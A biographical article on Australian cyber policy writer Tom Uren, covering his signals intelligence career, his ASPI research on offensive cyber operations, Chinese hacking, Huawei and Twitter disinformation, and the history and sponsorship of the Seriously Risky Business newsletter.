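# Tom Uren's career: from Australian signals intelligence and ASPI to Risky Business

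## Training in biology and fifteen years in signals intelligence

Tom Uren is an Australian writer on cyber security policy, not the Labor politician of the same name. Uren took a science degree at the Australian National University, researched the genetics of forest trees, and in the early 2000s joined the country's signals intelligence agency, now the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). By April 2018 Uren was at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank on defence and security that the Australian government set up and partly funds. Uren was a visiting fellow there on secondment and also held the title of senior analyst, according to *Tom Uren*, a short biography from Lawfare, a US publication on national security and law. In July 2021 Uren moved to Risky Business Media, a publisher of cyber security podcasts and newsletters that Patrick Gray founded in 2007.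 Risky Business' *People* page now lists Uren as "Policy and Intelligence Editor". Uren writes its weekly newsletter on cyber policy and intelligence, Seriously Risky Business, which Lawfare has republished since 2023, and also works on podcasts, including one with a security researcher who goes by The Grugq. In June 2026 the pair recorded an episode, *Between Two Nerds: Nerds at NATO* (2026), at NATO's CyCon conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn.

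### From forest trees to Defence

The fullest account of Uren's early years is a few paragraphs Uren wrote as the newsletter's new editor in *Seriously Risky Business is back!* (15 July 2021). The path into security "wasn't a straight line", Uren wrote. It began with a degree in biochemistry and molecular biology, followed by some time in the molecular genetics of forest trees. An earlier author note lists the degree as a BSc with honours, which in Australia usually means an extra year of research, and places the tree work at CSIRO, the national science agency. That note accompanied *Australia's Offensive Cyber Capability*, a policy brief for ASPI that Uren wrote with Fergus Hanson, head of the institute's International Cyber Policy Centre.

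Two scientific papers probably belong to this period. *Conservation and genetic diversity of microsatellite loci in the genus Eucalyptus* (Byrne, Marquez-Garcia and colleagues, 1996) lists a "T. Uren" as a co-author, and *A set of microsatellite markers for fingerprinting and breeding applications in Pinus radiata* (Devey, Bell and colleagues, 2002) lists a "T.L. Uren". Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from tree to tree, so a handful of microsatellites can identify an individual much as a fingerprint does. Byrne and colleagues described four in *Eucalyptus nitens* and found an average of 9.5 variants of each among 20 unrelated trees. Devey and colleagues developed fifty for radiata pine and chose the ten best suited to fingerprinting, quality control and breeding.

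It is an inference that this is the same Uren. G. F. Moran co-wrote both papers, and his address in Butcher, Glaubitz and Moran's *Applications for microsatellite markers in the domestication and conservation of forest trees* is CSIRO's forestry division in the Canberra area, so the surname, subject and workplace all fit. If the inference holds, biology was more than a brief first job, because the eucalypt paper predates the early 2000s by at least about four years. Uren's introduction does not explain the change of field.

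### The agency

Uren joined what was then the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), which he described to foreign readers as Australia's version of the American NSA or the British GCHQ. Signals intelligence is gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The organisation dates from April 1947, when the government formed a Defence Signals Bureau in Melbourne out of two wartime units. Few Australians knew of it for thirty years. The Australian Signals Directorate's *From a Bureau in Melbourne to a Directorate in Canberra* (2022) recounts that Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser declared its existence to Parliament only in 1977, after a royal commission into the intelligence services.

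In Uren's time DSD was part of the Defence Department, with no separate legal existence. It was renamed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) in 2013 to reflect its work for the whole of government, not only the military. More than a year later, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (2014) still referred to "that part of the Defence Department known as the Defence Signals Directorate". According to the Parliament of Australia's *Intelligence Services Amendment (Establishment of the Australian Signals Directorate) Bill 2018* (2018), a digest for members, the government introduced a bill in February 2018 to make ASD a statutory agency. The change took effect on 1 July 2018, and ASD remained within the Defence portfolio but with its own director-general reporting directly to the minister. By then Uren was already writing for ASPI.

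The Act sets out the agency's two long-standing tasks. The first is to gather intelligence on people and organisations abroad by capturing "electromagnetic energy, whether guided or unguided", which covers signals sent along a copper wire or optical fibre, for example, as well as radio in open air. The same clause includes electrical, magnetic and acoustic energy. The second task is to protect information that computers and networks store or carry. In 2014 the Act confined this help to federal and state authorities. Ten years later the Federal Register of Legislation's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (2024) extended it to foreign entities and, on certain conditions, to any other person or body, including private companies.

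DSD needed written authorisation from the minister before it set out to produce intelligence on an Australian citizen or permanent resident. The authorisation lasted six months at most. The minister had to be satisfied that the person was probably involved in a listed activity, such as acting for a foreign power or endangering someone's safety. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security could inspect the paperwork.

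In April 2016 Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull confirmed that Australia had an offensive cyber capability. This is a third kind of work within ASD, and Uren later wrote about it. Offensive cyber operations manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy computers, networks or data. Hanson and Uren's examples range from removing an account or changing a password to attacking an electricity network. Cyber espionage may use the same tools and techniques, but its purpose is to gather intelligence without affecting the system, preferably unnoticed. Turnbull announced in November 2016 that Australia was using the capability against Islamic State, and in June 2017 the government said it would also use it against organised cybercriminals overseas. A largely civilian ASD workforce carries out the operations. When the operations support the armed forces, the Chief of Joint Operations directs them under military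 rules of engagement.

The legal basis for this was weak at first, because the 2014 text of the legislation did not include disruption as a function. Hanson and Uren pointed to a clause about assisting other authorities with "other specialised technologies", and thought it would benefit from strengthening. The November 2024 text on the Federal Register of Legislation expressly includes a function to prevent and disrupt, by electronic means, cybercrime committed by people outside Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate now openly lists offensive cyber operations among its activities in *ASD's purpose*.

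Analysts disagree about whether one agency should both collect intelligence and carry out cyber attacks. In *Set cyberspace ablaze*, an episode of *Between Two Nerds* (The Grugq and Uren, 2026), The Grugq argued that cyber experts who answer to intelligence collectors leave many opportunities unexplored. The 2018 brief supports Australia's combined arrangement on the grounds that an agency that already gathers intelligence can feed it straight into an operation, an element Hanson and Uren called critical to the mission.

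### Collection, management and technical analysis

Uren named three kinds of work at ASD: collection operations, collection management and, for most of the time, leading technical analysis teams. He explained only the last, in one sentence. Official descriptions of such jobs are general, mostly recent and in some cases American. They describe what people with these titles do, so they can't establish what Uren himself did.

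Collection managers ration intelligence-gathering equipment. An antenna can point at only one satellite at a time, and the people who want intelligence always want more than the equipment can supply. A US Army manual on the website of the Federation of American Scientists gives the main purpose of collection management as answering the commander's questions while making the best use of scarce collection resources. *All-Source Collection Management*, a job profile from the US cyber security agency CISA, breaks the work into steps. The manager establishes who has the legal authority to collect what, takes the leadership's questions in order of priority, and works out which of the available means could answer each. The manager then issues a collection plan, checks whether it is producing answers, and reassigns equipment when it isn't or when events make the plan out of date.

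Collection operations ordinarily means carrying out such plans. The two jobs overlap with each other and with analysis. An analyst who learns how a network behaves, for example, also learns where to collect from it. A recent Australian Signals Directorate job advertisement, *ASD Level 6 Signals Intelligence Analyst*, lists duties that include studying technical and signals data to "craft collection strategies" and improve collection already under way.

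Uren wrote that technical analysis "involved understanding various technologies at the level of bits and bytes". The closest public description is perhaps the Australian Signals Directorate's job advertisement *ASD 6 Radio Frequency Signals Analyst*, which is for people who work as experts in small and medium-sized teams or lead them. Their work can include analysing protocols, the rules by which two devices format and exchange data. An intercepted digital signal is a run of ones and zeros, and before anyone can read the message, someone has to work out which of them are addresses, which are error checks and which are the message itself. The directorate's current job descriptions put signals intelligence team leaders at level 6, below two executive grades for managers and directors, but Uren doesn't mention his grade in his introduction.

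There are few jobs like this elsewhere because, as Uren put it, signals interception outside these agencies is "well… illegal". Yet in the same period, the defence minister, Marise Payne, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *New chapter for the Australian Signals Directorate* (2018) that competition from private employers was making it harder for ASD to recruit and keep staff. Although companies don't need anyone to intercept foreign communications, they have plenty of use for people who understand networks well enough to have done it.

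Uren also told readers in 2021 of a career focused on "state-backed espionage and offensive cyber operations". That description covers the ASPI years, when Uren researched the subject from outside, and the roles Uren listed at ASD are all in collection and analysis, so it is not a claim to have conducted offensive operations.

### What the record leaves out

In his written account of his government years, Uren names no operation, target or system. The law explains much of this. Under section 40 of the Act, as it stood in July 2014, present and former DSD staff who passed on information about the agency's work without approval faced up to two years in prison. Even the parliamentary committee that oversaw the intelligence agencies could examine only DSD's administration and spending, not its methods or particular operations. The Act also made it an offence to identify past or present staff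 of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, the foreign intelligence service that runs agents, but that section did not cover DSD. Even so, the author note in the 2018 brief mentions only "analytical and operational areas in Defence", while the 2021 introduction names the directorate.

This account relies on Uren's own words and on an employer's biography, which is presumably also based on information from him. The biographies agree on the main points, but that is weak corroboration if they share a source.

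The exact length of Uren's service at ASD is unclear. Risky Business credits Uren with "a 15 year career" there, after which Uren "left government service" for ASPI, but gives no start or end date. A biographical line from the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2019), dated 3 January 2019, described Uren as a visiting fellow at ASPI "seconded from the Department of Defence", and a seconded employee keeps their original job. (ASD had been a separate agency for six months by then, so either the line was out of date or its writer used the department's name loosely.) The secondment suggests that Uren joined ASPI well before leaving government employment, and the fifteen years may or may not include the overlap.

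Uren was publishing on the ASPI brief by 11 April 2018, on the website Open Forum. If the fifteen years ended when the secondment began, Uren joined DSD no later than April 2003, which fits "the early 2000s" well. If they included the secondment, to January 2019 or later, Uren joined in 2004 or later, which fits the phrase less well but is still possible. The first reading seems somewhat more likely, but fifteen is a round number, and an error of one year would be enough to remove the difference between the two.

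Uren wrote that in Defence intelligence "the culture is to say as little as possible". The job at ASPI was to hold informed opinions on cyber security and express them in print and in the media, which Uren called "quite a change". The earliest article in Open Forum's list of Uren's work, from April 2018, is titled "Unmasking Australia's offensive cyber capability".

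## Research and public argument at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute

The 2018 brief on offensive cyber operations introduced Uren as a visiting fellow in ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC). That October, Security Boulevard's *PRC Stealing Intellectual Property, Despite Agreements?* (2018) gave the title as "Visiting Fellow – Cybersecurity". Lawfare's biography, the source for "Senior Analyst", was written after Uren had left the job. None of the three uses "senior fellow". Uren probably became a senior analyst when the secondment ended and ASPI became Uren's employer, but this is a guess based on the order of the titles.

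ASPI was founded in 2001. It opened the ICPC in August 2013 because it thought Canberra needed a clearer approach to cyber security, according to The Strategist, the institute's commentary site. ASPI relies on sponsors as well as government funding, and the ICPC says in its reports that its work would be impossible without sponsors' support. The Australian Computer Society, a professional body, supported the 2018 brief, and its president wrote the foreword. Thales, a French defence and electronics company, supported a later study of Chinese disinformation. LittleSis' *John Frewen*, an entry in a volunteer-run database, also links ASPI with the US State Department and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

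This funding has drawn criticism, including from Beijing. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of grievances that included government funding for an "anti-China think tank", widely taken to mean ASPI. ASPI describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It names sponsors in its reports, which helps readers look for bias but doesn't rule it out.

Uren's position in 2018 raises a more specific concern than the sponsors do. He was on secondment from Defence while assessing an agency in the Defence portfolio, and the brief suggested that the government consider spending more on that agency's kind of work. Hanson and Uren wrote that there was "no reason to doubt" Defence's assurance that its operators follow the laws of armed conflict. They had some outside support for this, since the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security had reviewed cyber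 operations in Iraq and Syria and noted no problems of legality or propriety.

### Offensive cyber operations

Hanson and Uren wrote the brief partly to clear up public confusion. In June 2017, the government's announcement about overseas cybercriminals came on the same day as news of an Information Warfare Division in the armed forces. One major news site confused the two and reported that a military unit would target criminal hackers. Hanson and Uren warned that such careless messages could suggest that any state may attack people in other countries, including Australia, if it considers them criminals. They proposed that the defence minister speak about military operations and a law enforcement minister about the rest.

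According to the brief, the operations can reach targets anywhere in the world, including some that could not be bombed without unacceptable damage nearby. But a precise operation takes a long time to prepare, depends on intelligence about one particular system, and may fail after a routine software update. It is also unlikely to be decisive on its own. A government cannot show off the capability as a deterrent, because the other side would learn what to repair. Blunt attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, are cheap and easy, but Hanson and Uren considered them unusable by a responsible state.

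The brief lists an advantage "for a relatively modest cost" among the strengths and "constant, costly investment" among the weaknesses. This mixed view of cost may be why it recommends a cost–benefit analysis of substantial further spending without naming a sum. Its advice on staffing is more concrete: raise salaries, keep former employees on as security-cleared reservists, and let recruits do work classified at the lower level of SECRET while they wait for full vetting.

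Hanson and Uren's most contentious recommendation was that commanders should not always have to go back to national authorities for "clear-cut and time critical" decisions about cyber operations on the battlefield. They expected the armed forces to need these operations for local tasks such as protecting troops or jamming communications, and said the law might need updating to let commanders make such decisions. This would be faster, but much of their confidence in the existing system rested on central approval, in which the agency takes legal, foreign policy and national security advice from outside Defence before going to the minister. They didn't specify which decisions a commander could safely make without that approval.

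Uren, Bart Hogeveen and Hanson discussed definitions in a memo for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *GCSC Research Advisory Group Issue Brief 2*. Uren's slides, in *Defining Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, limit "cyber weapons" to software and systems that cause destruction through networks "and have no other possible uses". This deliberately narrow definition excludes a program that an administrator uses to wipe old disks, even though it can wipe an enemy's disks too. A treaty limited to cyber weapons would therefore miss much of what attackers use. Uren's recommendations deal instead with the market in software flaws, how governments decide whether to disclose flaws they have found, faster patching, and care in containing the effects of an operation. The slides include the attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, as an example of a focused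 operation, though a focused operation can still be unlawful.

Hanson and Uren called the government "remarkably transparent" about its capability, a judgement that now looks generous. The Strategist's *Australia needs to talk more openly about offensive cyber operations* noted that when a reporter asked after November 2023 whether Australia was striking back at attackers, the defence minister, Richard Marles, said only that it had "a full range of capabilities". By then the United States and Britain had published doctrines. In the *Director-General ASD speech to the Lowy Institute*, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate had promised that every mission was "targeted and proportionate", but outsiders have little means of checking this.

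### Chinese theft of intellectual property

Governments have long treated spying on each other's armed forces and ministries as normal, but in September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies to help those companies' competitors. The G20 reaffirmed the principle, and in April 2017 China made a similar commitment to Australia, as The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) recounts. In *Hacking for cash*, Hanson, Uren, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samantha Hoffman of the ICPC asked whether China had kept its commitments to the United States, Australia and Germany.

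They used public information and interviews with government officials. The news report *China persisting with intellectual property theft in violation of international commitments* quoted their conclusion that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach of its agreements" with all three countries.

The American evidence is awkward because hacking did fall after the 2015 deal. Segal wrote the American section, and The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* sets out his explanation. Many Chinese military hackers had been working for private gain after hours, using infrastructure they had built on duty, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign made that dangerous. On this account, the timing was largely a coincidence and the decline was never likely to last. In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, Segal added that there was now evidence Beijing had adapted its methods.

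Hanson and Uren drew the conclusions on Australia, where the case was thinner. They acknowledged "limited public evidence of commercial cyber espionage" and relied more on how officials privately regarded China. They then made the shortage of evidence part of their argument, noting that the government had never publicly named China and that this silence was perhaps "the start of the explanation" for its ineffective response. This is a plausible criticism of policy, but it isn't evidence of commercial espionage. The wording of the pledges makes a violation even harder to prove, because only theft for a commercial purpose breaks them, and a hacker who copies an aircraft design may want it for the air force, a manufacturer or both.

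Uren returned to the subject in August 2020 with a solo article, "Opportunism drives China's cyber-attacks", listed by Open Forum. He argued that the rise in attacks on Australia still reflected a desire for Western technology more than an attempt to apply political pressure.

### Huawei and the 5G network

On 23 August 2018 the Australian government effectively barred the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from supplying equipment for 5G mobile networks, as *China's Huawei, ZTE blocked from Australia's 5G network* (2018) reported. ASPI's staff had been writing about the decision all year, and the institute collected the articles in *Huawei and Australia's 5G Network*. APO, a catalogue of policy research, lists the collection among Uren's publications, but ASPI presents it as "a range of views" from The Strategist and two newspapers, so the views in it are not necessarily Uren's.

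Much of the technical argument was about whether a network's core can be safely separated from its radio network. The Strategist's *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network* explains that the core handles sensitive functions such as billing and subscriber records, while the radio network links towers and handsets. Australia had previously kept suppliers it distrusted out of the core. For 5G, the government decided that no combination of security controls would reduce the risk enough. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate had wanted Chinese telecoms companies banned from the 5G network, according to the Associated Press' *Spy chief wanted ban on China telecoms from Australian 5G* (2018).

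Huawei disputed both the technical claim and the suspicion behind it. Two months before the ban, its Australian chairman, John Lord (2018), said in *National Press Club Of Australia Speech* that none of the many accusations against the company had been proven. The company also said it would never give Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies. Jeremy Mitchell, Huawei's director of corporate and public affairs, later rejected the claim that the edge of a 5G network could not be secured. He cited other equipment makers, the body that sets 5G standards, and Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

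ASPI's writers also drew on British experience but reached the opposite conclusion. Britain had a centre for testing Huawei's equipment, with a board that reported on its work. The Strategist's "Huawei lessons from the United Kingdom" found that over four reports the board had grown less confident that testing could manage the risk, even as the testers improved. Mitchell's evidence and the board's can both be right, because his is about whether a well-designed network can contain a bad component, while the board's is about how well Huawei builds its components.

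Neither settles the political objection. Danielle Cave, in The Strategist's *Australia and the great Huawei debate*, stressed that a company's home government may be able to direct it in secret. Peter Jennings, then ASPI's director, extended the argument to Chinese ownership of gas and electricity networks, as quoted in SLDinfo's *Huawei, 5G Networks* (2019). If the fear is of what Beijing might order in future, a clean record does little to address it. But the same reasoning could also apply to American suppliers, and *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network* itself raises the question of why anyone should trust them after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance.

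Some security specialists preferred to manage the risk. *5G Cyber Security*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argued that the right policy depends on a country's circumstances, including its experience and available suppliers. In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from only the most sensitive parts of its network. Six months later, after new American sanctions on the company, it ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. Australia's ban proved more durable politically. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2022), the Labor opposition had promised to take the security agencies' advice on infrastructure. A Labor government had also kept Huawei out of the national broadband network in 2012.

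### Covert influence on Twitter

Uren's part in the disinformation research is much easier to establish. On 19 August 2019, Twitter released data on 940 accounts it had suspended and linked to the Chinese state, including about 3.6 million of their tweets. Within weeks, Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019) published *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall*, an analysis of how the accounts had been used against the protests in Hong Kong.

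They drew maps of which accounts retweeted which. A carefully planned campaign forms tight clusters around the communities it wants to influence, as the Russian accounts that targeted American politics between 2015 and 2017 did. The Hong Kong network had no such clusters. Several of the accounts at its centre in June 2019 promoted the sex industry. Many were old spam or marketing accounts, which resellers sell for a few dollars or less. More than 630 tweets contained phrases such as "test new owner". One account with 14,000 followers was advertised for auction in October 2016 and announced its new owner four days later.

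Uren and his co-authors found that only 112 accounts and about 1,600 tweets, or fewer than one tweet in two thousand, directly targeted the Hong Kong protests. Far more tweets, at least 38,732 from 618 accounts, attacked Guo Wengui, a businessman who had fled to the United States and accused senior Chinese officials of corruption. These attacks began in April 2017, five days after Interpol issued a notice for his arrest. One account posted the same attack 41 times over seven months, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour, which suggests it used a scheduling program.

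Three smaller campaigns followed the news closely:

| Target | Dates | Tweets found |
|---|---|---|
| Gui Minhai, a Swedish publisher detained in China | 23 January to 23 February 2018 | at least 350 |
| Yu Wensheng, a human rights lawyer | mostly 23 to 31 January 2018 | about 218 |
| Army veterans arrested after a pension protest | 9 December 2018 | at least 683 |

The discovery of these earlier campaigns is probably the study's most valuable result. Uren and his colleagues could not verify Twitter's attribution of the accounts, but if it was right, covert Chinese operations on Western platforms were at least two years old. The finding that the Hong Kong effort was crude and hurried is less certain, because Twitter had not explained how it chose the accounts. If its methods mainly caught clumsy accounts, the sample would look clumsy even if the rest of the operation was not. Uren and his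 colleagues acknowledged that activity may have moved to better accounts outside the data.

APO also lists Uren as a contributor to the follow-up, ASPI's *Retweeting Through the Great Firewall* (2020). This time Twitter gave the ICPC the data in advance. It covered almost 24,000 accounts but only 350,000 tweets, about 15 per account, compared with more than 3,800 per account in the earlier data. The accounts posted more between 8 am and 5 pm Beijing time on weekdays and less at weekends, according to The Strategist's *Twitter data shows China using fake accounts to spread propaganda* (2020). Twitter is blocked in mainland China, so ordinary users there are unlikely to explain the pattern. The office hours suggest paid work, but they don't identify the employer or establish the location, since Hong Kong and Taiwan share Beijing's time zone.

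The campaign had by then turned to protests in the United States, and one image showed the Statue of Liberty kneeling on George Floyd, the Black man a Minneapolis police officer had killed that May. ASPI also argued that covert activity accompanied the public messages of Chinese diplomats and state media. Twitter disputed parts of this. The Strategist conceded that states can hire contractors to hide their involvement, and that genuine patriots may behave much like an organised network.

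Twitter's role calls for some caution because the company supplied the data for both reports and supported a separate ICPC project, though it did not pay for the 2019 study. The 2019 report discloses this, and the later disagreement suggests the researchers were not simply repeating the company's position.

Uren's opinion pieces said more than the reports did about what governments should do. In "More arms won't win the political war", which Open Forum dates to 25 August 2019, he argued that the Australian government was giving up the high ground by saying too little about foreign disinformation. He and Hanson had made a similar complaint about its refusal to accuse China of stealing intellectual property.

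### Encryption and help for the police

Uren's other ASPI papers included *Clean pipes*, which considered whether internet providers should protect their customers from online threats by default, and *Digital government services*, which looked at how public websites can cope with sudden surges in demand. In a July 2021 article, Uren recommended more use of cloud computing to handle such surges.

After Uren had moved to Risky Business, ASPI published a paper of his, *The future of assistance to law enforcement in an end-to-end encrypted world* (2022), as the government was preparing to reform its surveillance laws. For decades, police with a warrant could ask a telephone company to intercept a suspect's calls. End-to-end encryption removes that option because only the sender and recipient can read the message, so the company cannot give police a readable copy.

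Australia had already legislated on the problem at the end of 2018, when it gave the attorney-general power to order a communications provider to build a new means of interception, as the Carnegie Endowment describes. Hardy (2020), in *Australia's encryption laws*, asked whether the controversial law met a practical need or served a political strategy. Mann, Daly and Molnar (2020) drew attention to the law's reach beyond Australia, since it also applies to foreign companies whose services Australians use.

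Uren's paper examined what help companies could still give as strong encryption spread. It began with the value of traditional interception. In 2019–20 authorities issued 3,677 new interception warrants, and the information contributed to 2,685 arrests and 2,652 convictions. These figures show that police used interception heavily, but not how many of the convictions depended on it or how far encryption had reduced its value. The paper presents that reduction as something officials "assert".

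The paper set out options for service providers, including ways to protect children on social media. Uren discussed the risks and benefits of these options at the launch with Brendan Dowling of the Department of Home Affairs and Clair Deevy of WhatsApp, according to ASPI's invitation. The Strategist article *End-to-end encryption is good for democracies* cited the paper in support of solutions that leave encryption intact. Police can often find leads in metadata, such as the record of who contacted whom and when. Metadata is a partial substitute for message content, according to the article, because content makes it much easier to gather the evidence for a warrant.

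Privacy groups object to some of the substitutes too. *State access to encrypted data* (2022), a paper for EU institutions and governments by the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that metadata is sensitive enough to deserve the same protection as content. Police can also get around encryption by hacking a suspect's phone and reading messages there. EDRi wants a presumptive ban on such hacking until governments adopt proper safeguards, and it sets eleven conditions that any hacking operation would have to meet.

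## How the Seriously Risky Business newsletter began, changed hands and reached Lawfare

Uren relaunched Seriously Risky Business in July 2021, sixteen months after it began and following a four-month break in publication. Brett Winterford was its founding editor, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a Californian charity with a grants programme on cyber policy, funded its launch.

### Winterford's year

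On 7 February 2020 the Hewlett Foundation awarded Risky Business $120,000 to create a "written news analysis service" over twelve months. The foundation's grant record, *Risky Business*, lists the intended readers as decision makers in government, civil society, universities and business who needed technical subjects explained both briefly and in depth. The foundation had already given Risky Business $28,000 in April 2019 towards a podcast on cyber policy, and $35,000 for six podcast interviews the day before the newsletter grant.

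The newsletter's start can be dated to either of two editions in March 2020. The pilot, Winterford's *Srsly Risky Biz* (2020), went out on Friday 13 March and opened with the trial of a former CIA developer whom a jury had declined to convict of leaking the agency's hacking tools. The following Wednesday, 18 March, Winterford welcomed readers to "the first edition", which began with ransomware at a hospital in the Czech city of Brno. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.) He introduced himself that week in a livestream on the security of remote working, which the pandemic had just made urgent.

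Much of the format dates from those two editions. Winterford ran half a dozen news items, each with a line or two of opinion, then a list of reasons to be cheerful, then very short items called "Shorts". The list had five reasons in the pilot and three in the first edition, and Uren kept it at three. The newsletter still had both the list and "Shorts" in 2026.

The newsletter soon had a regular Tuesday schedule. That spring, Risky Business (2020) also published longer articles on internet voting and a three-part series on why deterrence in cyberspace wasn't working. These fit the "analytical stories" promised in the grant.

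On 3 February 2021 the Hewlett Foundation renewed the grant for another year because, it said, the newsletter had "quickly become a trusted platform". The foundation was explaining its own spending, so this is little evidence of how many people read the newsletter. The newsletter stopped five weeks later. The last edition that Risky Business lists under Winterford's name is dated 9 March 2021, and his biography on its site lists him as working for the company "from 2020 to 2021".

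### The relaunch

On 15 July 2021, subscribers received an announcement that the newsletter would return "with a new author". In it, Uren called himself "the new editor" and promised his first edition on 22 July, nineteen weeks after Winterford's last. He gave no reason for the break.

"Author" proved the more accurate word, since by the end of that year the credits listed Uren as the newsletter's writer and Patrick Gray as its editor. Uren's title, Policy and Intelligence Editor, refers to a subject area, as a newspaper's "politics editor" does, and his byline shortens it to "Policy & Intelligence".

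In the same introduction, Uren said he looked forward to covering commercial and criminal hacking as well as state-backed hacking. This was a bigger change for him than for the readers, since Winterford had written about ransomware from the start.

Catalin Cimpanu joined Risky Business in 2022 as its second newsletter writer and now produces Risky Bulletin three times a week. Risky Business' *About* page describes Cimpanu's newsletter as a news briefing and Uren's as "a macro look" at the issues behind the news, emphasizing government policy and intelligence. This leaves Uren free to pick two or three stories a week and argue about them. Uren's editions end with a few extracts from Cimpanu's newsletter.

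Uren also hosts two podcasts, both running by November 2023, which share a feed with the company's news bulletins. On one, Seriously Risky Business, he and a co-host discuss that week's newsletter. The co-host has changed over time. Risky Business' *Risky Bulletin*, the feed's episode list, includes a discussion of Chinese and American chatbots between Uren and Amberleigh Jack, the company's producer and editor. By May 2026 the co-host was James Wilson, the company's enterprise technology editor, as in Wilson and Uren's *After Mythos, US government weighs AI regulation* (2026).

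Between Two Nerds, with The Grugq, is less tied to the week's news. In a typical episode, he and Uren spend about half an hour discussing one question, such as whether publicly exposing a state's hackers can deter it from spying.

### Who pays for it

Risky Business names the newsletter's backers at the top of each edition. Risky Business' *Newsletters*, an archive page from 2020, lists only the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative in Winterford's first year. An archive page from late 2021 adds three more: AustCyber, a government-backed body that promoted Australia's cyber security industry, and the security companies CyberCX and Proofpoint, which the newsletter called its "founding corporate sponsors".

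| Edition | Writer | Editor | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Winterford | none credited | Hewlett Foundation |
| December 2021 | Uren | Gray | Hewlett Foundation, AustCyber, CyberCX, Proofpoint |
| October 2022 | Uren | Gray, with help from Cimpanu | Hewlett Foundation, Proofpoint |
| May 2026 | Uren | Jack | PortSwigger |
| Mid-2026 | Uren | Gray and Jack | Airlock Digital |

The Hewlett Foundation gave less as the companies arrived. Its third grant for the newsletter, made on 23 March 2022, was for $75,000. After the collaboration with Lawfare began in 2023, editions credited Lawfare, the foundation and that week's sponsor.

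By 2026 the weekly sponsor was the newsletter's only credited funder. PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, sponsored the 7 May edition, Uren's *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (2026), and Knocknoc, another security company, sponsored his *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Neither edition credits a foundation. Risky Business was still listing new editions, and new episodes of both podcasts, in late November 2026.

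The newsletter began with charitable funding but now depends, as far as its credits show, on the industry it covers. Its sponsors sell protection against the threats Uren writes about, so they gain when readers worry more about those threats or when a government makes protection compulsory. Even if no sponsor asks for anything, a writer who knows which companies have booked the next few weeks might be a little slower to pick up a story about a security failure at one of them, and readers would have no way to notice if the story never ran.

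The company is small, which makes this harder to manage. Gray edits Uren's copy and has the last word on the newsletter, but as chief executive and publisher he is also responsible for the company's income. A commercial manager, Tirryn Ferrier, looks after the sponsors, which partly separates sales from the writing. Adam Boileau, who co-hosts the main Risky Business podcast with Gray, for a time held a senior job at CyberCX, one of the newsletter's 2021 sponsors. Risky Business disclosed that job on its website.

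Uren does some of the sponsored work himself. In one episode that Risky Business labels "Sponsored", he interviews Mastercard's chief security officer about why the company went into threat intelligence. Sponsors can also appear in the newsletter. Uren's *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, the mid-2026 edition that Airlock Digital paid for, includes a video of Wilson interviewing the company's two co-founders about attackers who use AI to work out what security software can detect. The news items around it also discuss hacking with AI, so the advertisement and the journalism cover similar subjects.

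One of those co-founders, David Cottingham, had pitched Airlock's product on another Risky Business podcast in 2020. The sponsor may change from week to week, but some have been customers of the company for years.

Most of the safeguards that Risky Business has made public are disclosures of who paid. That 2020 podcast, Snake Oilers, consists entirely of paid sales pitches, and Risky Business told listeners that "vendors give us money so they can come on to the show". It also told listeners when a Hewlett grant had paid for an episode.

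The newsletter also corrects its mistakes openly. Winterford began an August 2020 edition by admitting that the previous one had wrongly reported that the US had ordered two Chinese consulates to close. The US had ordered only the one in Houston to close, and the other was an American consulate that China had shut.

Labels show readers who paid, but they don't stop a writer from skipping a story. A written rule on covering sponsors would be more useful for that. The company's "About" and staff pages don't include one.

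Uren's criticism of large technology companies is some evidence of his independence, though weaker than it looks. *Microsoft's Sociopathic Cybersecurity Pedantry* (2022) accused the company of giving only lip service to security, partly because Office 365 allowed an insecure form of encryption. But the corporate sponsor at the time was Proofpoint, which competes with Microsoft in email security. There is no sign that Proofpoint influenced the piece, but equally harsh criticism of Proofpoint would have been much stronger evidence of independence.

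Foundation money has fewer of these problems, because the Hewlett Foundation has no security product to sell. It does have its own aims, which its grants to Lawfare describe as "field-building", meaning developing new experts on cyber policy and giving them a voice in public debate. It also paid for the newsletter a year at a time, so Risky Business could not count on the money lasting.

### Republication by Lawfare

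On 22 September 2023 the Hewlett Foundation awarded Lawfare $200,000 over twelve months for a collaboration with Risky Business Media, according to the foundation's *Lawfare*. This is the foundation's largest known payment connected with the newsletter. Its stated purpose was to help Lawfare educate the public with nonpartisan analysis and to bring "new perspectives" to the field. The description doesn't specify how much of the money, if any, was for Risky Business.

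The earliest traceable Lawfare edition, Uren's *LockBit's Disastrous Success + Banks Dragged Kicking and Screaming to Combat Fraud* (2023), came out eight weeks later, on 17 November. Eugenia Lostri edited it for Lawfare. An editor's note explained the collaboration and directed readers to the full version on Substack, a newsletter platform.

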